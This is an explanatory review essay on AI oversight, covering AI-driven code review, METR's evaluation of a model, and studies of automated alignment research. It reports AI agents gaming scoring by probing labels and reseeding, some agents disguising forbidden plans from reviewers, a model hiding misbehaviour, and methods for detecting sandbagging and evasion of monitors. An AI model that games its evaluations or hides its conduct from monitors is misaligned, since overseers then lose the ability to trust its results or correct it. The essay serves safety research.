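Most model-written work gets ordinary review rather than an investigation like METR's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how that review changed at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

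Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the number of contributors also rose. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The last two columns of the table combine the changing shares with the growth in volume, so they are approximate.

| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
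|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Review with a comment by a person | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Review by AI | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| No review by a person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Much of the additional human review consisted of approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while these approvals roughly doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in comments per line in open-source AI projects.

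He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. This is useful evidence against obvious damage, but both measures depend on somebody noticing a fault. If reviewers and users notice fewer faults, the measures could stay flat while the number of hidden faults grows. He and colleagues add that the measures don't capture incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain.

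The study also counts the changes AI reviewed but not the faults it caught. The company gave developers unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its productivity gains as closer to an upper limit than an average. Other companies whose output grows less may have more time to review each change.

### What developers offer as evidence of safety

Developers now publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Some also prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Writing the argument out lets a critic challenge one step at a time. The evidence still comes from verifiers, and OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case.

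METR reasons in a similar way in its assessment of Sol. It starts from benchmark scores and trends, infers that Sol is not far beyond other leading models, and concludes that Sol falls below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. If the benchmarks reject many correct programs, their scores could understate what Sol can do, which would weaken the first step. An argument that the ExploitGym agents were safe to run might have relied on their being isolated. That assumption would have been false even if the developer had measured each agent's abilities accurately.

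Evidence about a model's intentions can be hard to interpret even when the tests work. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Suppose monitors catch 50 of one model's 100 violations but record only five by its successor. The successor may have committed 10 violations, with monitors still catching half, or 100, with monitors catching only one in twenty. Reviewers can't tell which from the count alone. METR argues that ruling out the possibility that the successor is better at evading monitors requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a conventional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

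The terms of access also affect how much the public can rely on an outside evaluator. For the Sol evaluation, METR received a version of the model without its usual safeguards and could read its unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

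METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation beyond the computing credits. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove any private information from the report, apart from a description of the scope and terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its main findings.

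An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company on a continuing basis, could avoid some of these limits. METR's team could return, question researchers and ask for more data, which is how it discovered that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. But it couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. It also didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

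## Automated alignment research as a source of oversight

METR's investigators used AI agents to read logs faster than people could. Agents might also invent better ways to check AI systems, so compute spent on their research could improve oversight indirectly. The precision ceiling limits what a developer can gain by drawing more samples with a given verifier. If the developer instead spends the compute on agents that do research, and they build a better verifier, the ceiling rises.

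Much of the argument that automated alignment research could help with oversight comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, has more promising ideas than people to test them. Agents could work on problems with a clear measure of success, leaving vaguer ones to people. In principle, thousands of agents could do months of research in hours. If they found general methods for training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels, developers could use those methods to train agents for work that is hard to score, such as planning a research project. Those agents could then help build the verifiers that people still lack.

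Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a poor sense of which ideas are worth trying. Evaluation could then become the bottleneck. If agents propose 1,000 methods, of which 10 work, and the evaluation passes all 10 along with 5% of the rest, about 60 methods pass and only about one in six of them works. Doubling the number of agents would double both the working and the failing methods that pass, leaving the share that works unchanged.

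### Research with an automatic score

In the study, published in April 2026, nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. A 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled which of two chat responses was better, and the agents looked for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on those labels. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings. A server scored the agents' ideas by the performance gap recovered, where a score of 1 means the larger model performed as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

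Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They did best when each began from a different, loosely described idea. Without different starting ideas, they soon converged on similar approaches. Prescribing a workflow also worsened their results.

The figure of 0.97 may be inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. They therefore tested two of the methods on other tasks. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human-tuned methods had recovered about half as much. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding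 results worse.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original task, so the trial is weak evidence of how the best method would do at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the larger model's preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

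The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the student choose that answer.
- In coding, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones were correct.
- Some trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
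- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacks. But when the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. The researchers could disqualify only the hacks they noticed, so the results on other tasks are better evidence than the 0.97.

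### Ten faults with existing benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and answering confidently when unsure. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing how it performed, and train the model for about 30 minutes.

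A separate evaluator measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that makes no progress on even one benchmark scores zero, so an agent has to improve on all of them. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, which blocked the label-guessing trick from the April study. A monitor also read each method's code before training.

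For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered. A Claude model was both auditor and judge in Petri, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected both the agents' methods and the audit.

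The check for damage to other abilities was fairly weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore have come with a real loss of usefulness.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For three of them, no human idea both passed the abilities check and scored above zero. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upward, and Chen and colleagues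 don't treat the results as a direct comparison of agents and researchers.

In a more informative test, agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so agents may already need little guidance about what to try on problems of this kind. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

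Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. However, the monitors used the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

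Another experiment was closer to the case that matters for oversight, in which a model helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well its method works.

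The August study relied on verifiers that people had already built. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks exist for them, and contrast the faults with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which are much harder to score. Without a benchmark for a new or rare fault, the agents have nothing to improve against. The study is good evidence that agents can use existing verifiers to fix models, but it doesn't show that they can build the missing ones.

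### The same model without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions that had no score to optimise. Both came from unpublished conference papers. One was about controlling the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting changes in the data a model receives. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

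They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in rented hardware, but their judgement was much worse. One tried a few possible signals for detecting changed data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. The other planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had spent less than half of their model budget when they finished.

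The agents' papers also went through repeated AI review. The reviewer built into the agents' setup never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A reviewer like this might eventually provide a useful training signal for research. But both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Measuring how often the reviewer accepts good papers would require testing it on good papers.

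Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same problems. But two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews and much of the other material so that readers can check their interpretation.

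Opus 4.8 was also the researcher in the August study, so the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. The August agents made many scored attempts at each fault and needed only one to succeed. The agents in this experiment had to decide whether an idea was promising and whether the evidence was good enough. Building a verifier for something nobody can yet measure requires the same kind of judgement.

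### Errors that reviewers would also miss

If agents take on such work, people may be unable to tell when it is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

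One such task is deciding what can be inferred from a measurement about a model's behaviour in use. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far those results apply to the model the developers want to release.

Combining evidence from several studies is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous model. If they are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. But suppose they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and none of them can expose the model if it is. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 10%, even if each study is correct on its own terms, and more studies built on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

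People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch in automated research. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents built from the same model are likely to make related mistakes, and they may produce too much work for anyone to review carefully. They may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the tested model what the test is for. More advanced research could depend on arguments that no person can follow.

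In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, the medium that supposedly carried light, before abandoning it. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Chen and colleagues respond that their agents avoid this problem because an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works. The benchmark can establish that a score improved, but not that the score represents behaviour in use, and they acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may eventually design the metrics as well, so a flaw in one metric would affect all the research that optimises for it.

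Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. The first is to train agents on tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. Anthropic hopes to use weak-to-strong methods for vaguer research tasks, which is a version of this approach. But someone who can't grade the harder tasks also can't measure whether the skill carried over.

Developers could also use scalable oversight to break hard judgements into smaller, easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Existing protocols, including debate, lack a satisfactory way to combine many uncertain answers that depend on each other. Even so, breaking up the problem would help if people judged the smaller questions more reliably than the original one.

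### Answers that people can check by running code

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, plans to train a model specifically for oversight. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about another model by turning them into Python programs. A program can change the other model's input, internal activations or training and measure the effect.

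To look for sandbagging, a program could work as follows:

1. It has a language model write 20 tasks of a chosen kind.
2. It gives each task to the model under study twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Another language model rates the skill shown in each reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

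The assistant's job is to find kinds of task for which the program answers yes.

Transluce would first train the assistant to predict some of the outputs of a huge number of such programs from the others. Steinhardt says this training data can never be "wrong", because running a program gives the correct answer. Transluce would next use reinforcement learning on oversight tasks with verified answers, and then train the assistant to handle questions in ordinary language.

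In use, the assistant would supply both the program and an example that passes it. A person could then run the code to confirm the result without relying on the assistant's honesty.

The person still has to decide whether the program tests for the right thing. In the sandbagging example, the result depends on the rating model and the 1.5-point threshold. If the model under study recognises the tasks as a test even without the label, it may do equally badly both times, and the program will detect no sandbagging. As with formal proofs, the check can be exact even when the statement being checked doesn't match what people meant. Failing to find a passing example is also much weaker evidence than confirming one.

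Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that programs of this kind can express any well-defined oversight question. If so, Transluce would have an almost unlimited supply of training data with known answers, which is what Bowkis and colleagues say alignment research lacks. They might reply that the most important questions, such as whether a body of evidence justifies releasing a model, are hard because nobody knows how to define them that well. Transluce published this as a plan in July 2026, with stages meant to show early whether it is working.

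### What the disagreement turns on

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and co-wrote the April study, doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he thinks a "much easier" goal is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". He is hopeful partly because he thinks leading models have become better aligned with each generation, but he concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since today's models aren't really superhuman.

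Critics doubt that models' good behaviour so far justifies that much trust. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute told Transformer that a model's conduct as a chatbot or limited assistant is very little evidence of how it would act if it were more independent and capable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work. Separate rewards for honesty, like those in OpenAI's confessions experiment, might reduce this problem, but nobody has shown that they work for research that the grader can't follow.

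In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and he calls the available fixes "promising but partial". If he is right, a model trained this way to do safety research might try to make its work look convincing whether or not it is correct. Supporters of automation can point to the August study, where monitoring and hidden tests kept every detected cheat out of the reported results. That is encouraging for research with good tests, but Christiano's concern applies most to research without them.

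Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the first agents are not scheming, so their objection would still apply if Leike got an automated researcher with good intentions. People would still have to recognise its honest mistakes. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' ideas currently takes far less time than coming up with them would. They expect this to change if developers optimise only for results, and suggest also training agents to keep their work understandable. The two groups agree about much of the problem but differ in how much they expect checkable research to achieve.

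In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate and co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, discussed the wider question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records Yudkowsky's view that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, which means aligning systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed. His paper with Bowkis likewise treats the obstacles as open research problems and proposes ways to work on them.

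Yet Irving is not confident there is enough time. When 80,000 Hours asked him when developers should slow down, he answered "already", though he thinks it would be hard for any one company to do so alone. Christiano also thinks developers should probably slow down now. He expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, and puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

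Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a technical solution might not be enough to answer it. Companies would also have to use the solution and act on unwelcome results. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, which gives his view some support. OpenAI's decision to stop using two flawed coding benchmarks shows that companies can respond to evidence that a verifier is bad, although withdrawing a benchmark is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

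Automation could also make the shortage of time worse. Progress in capabilities is easier to measure, so agents may speed it up more than they speed up alignment. Chen and colleagues also warn of this, because serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, while their own experiments took about 30 minutes each. More compute for AI researchers would then improve oversight but leave it further behind the systems it has to check.

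Experiments could narrow some of these disagreements. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. They also suggest testing agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training cutoff, so that the testers have answers the agents haven't seen.
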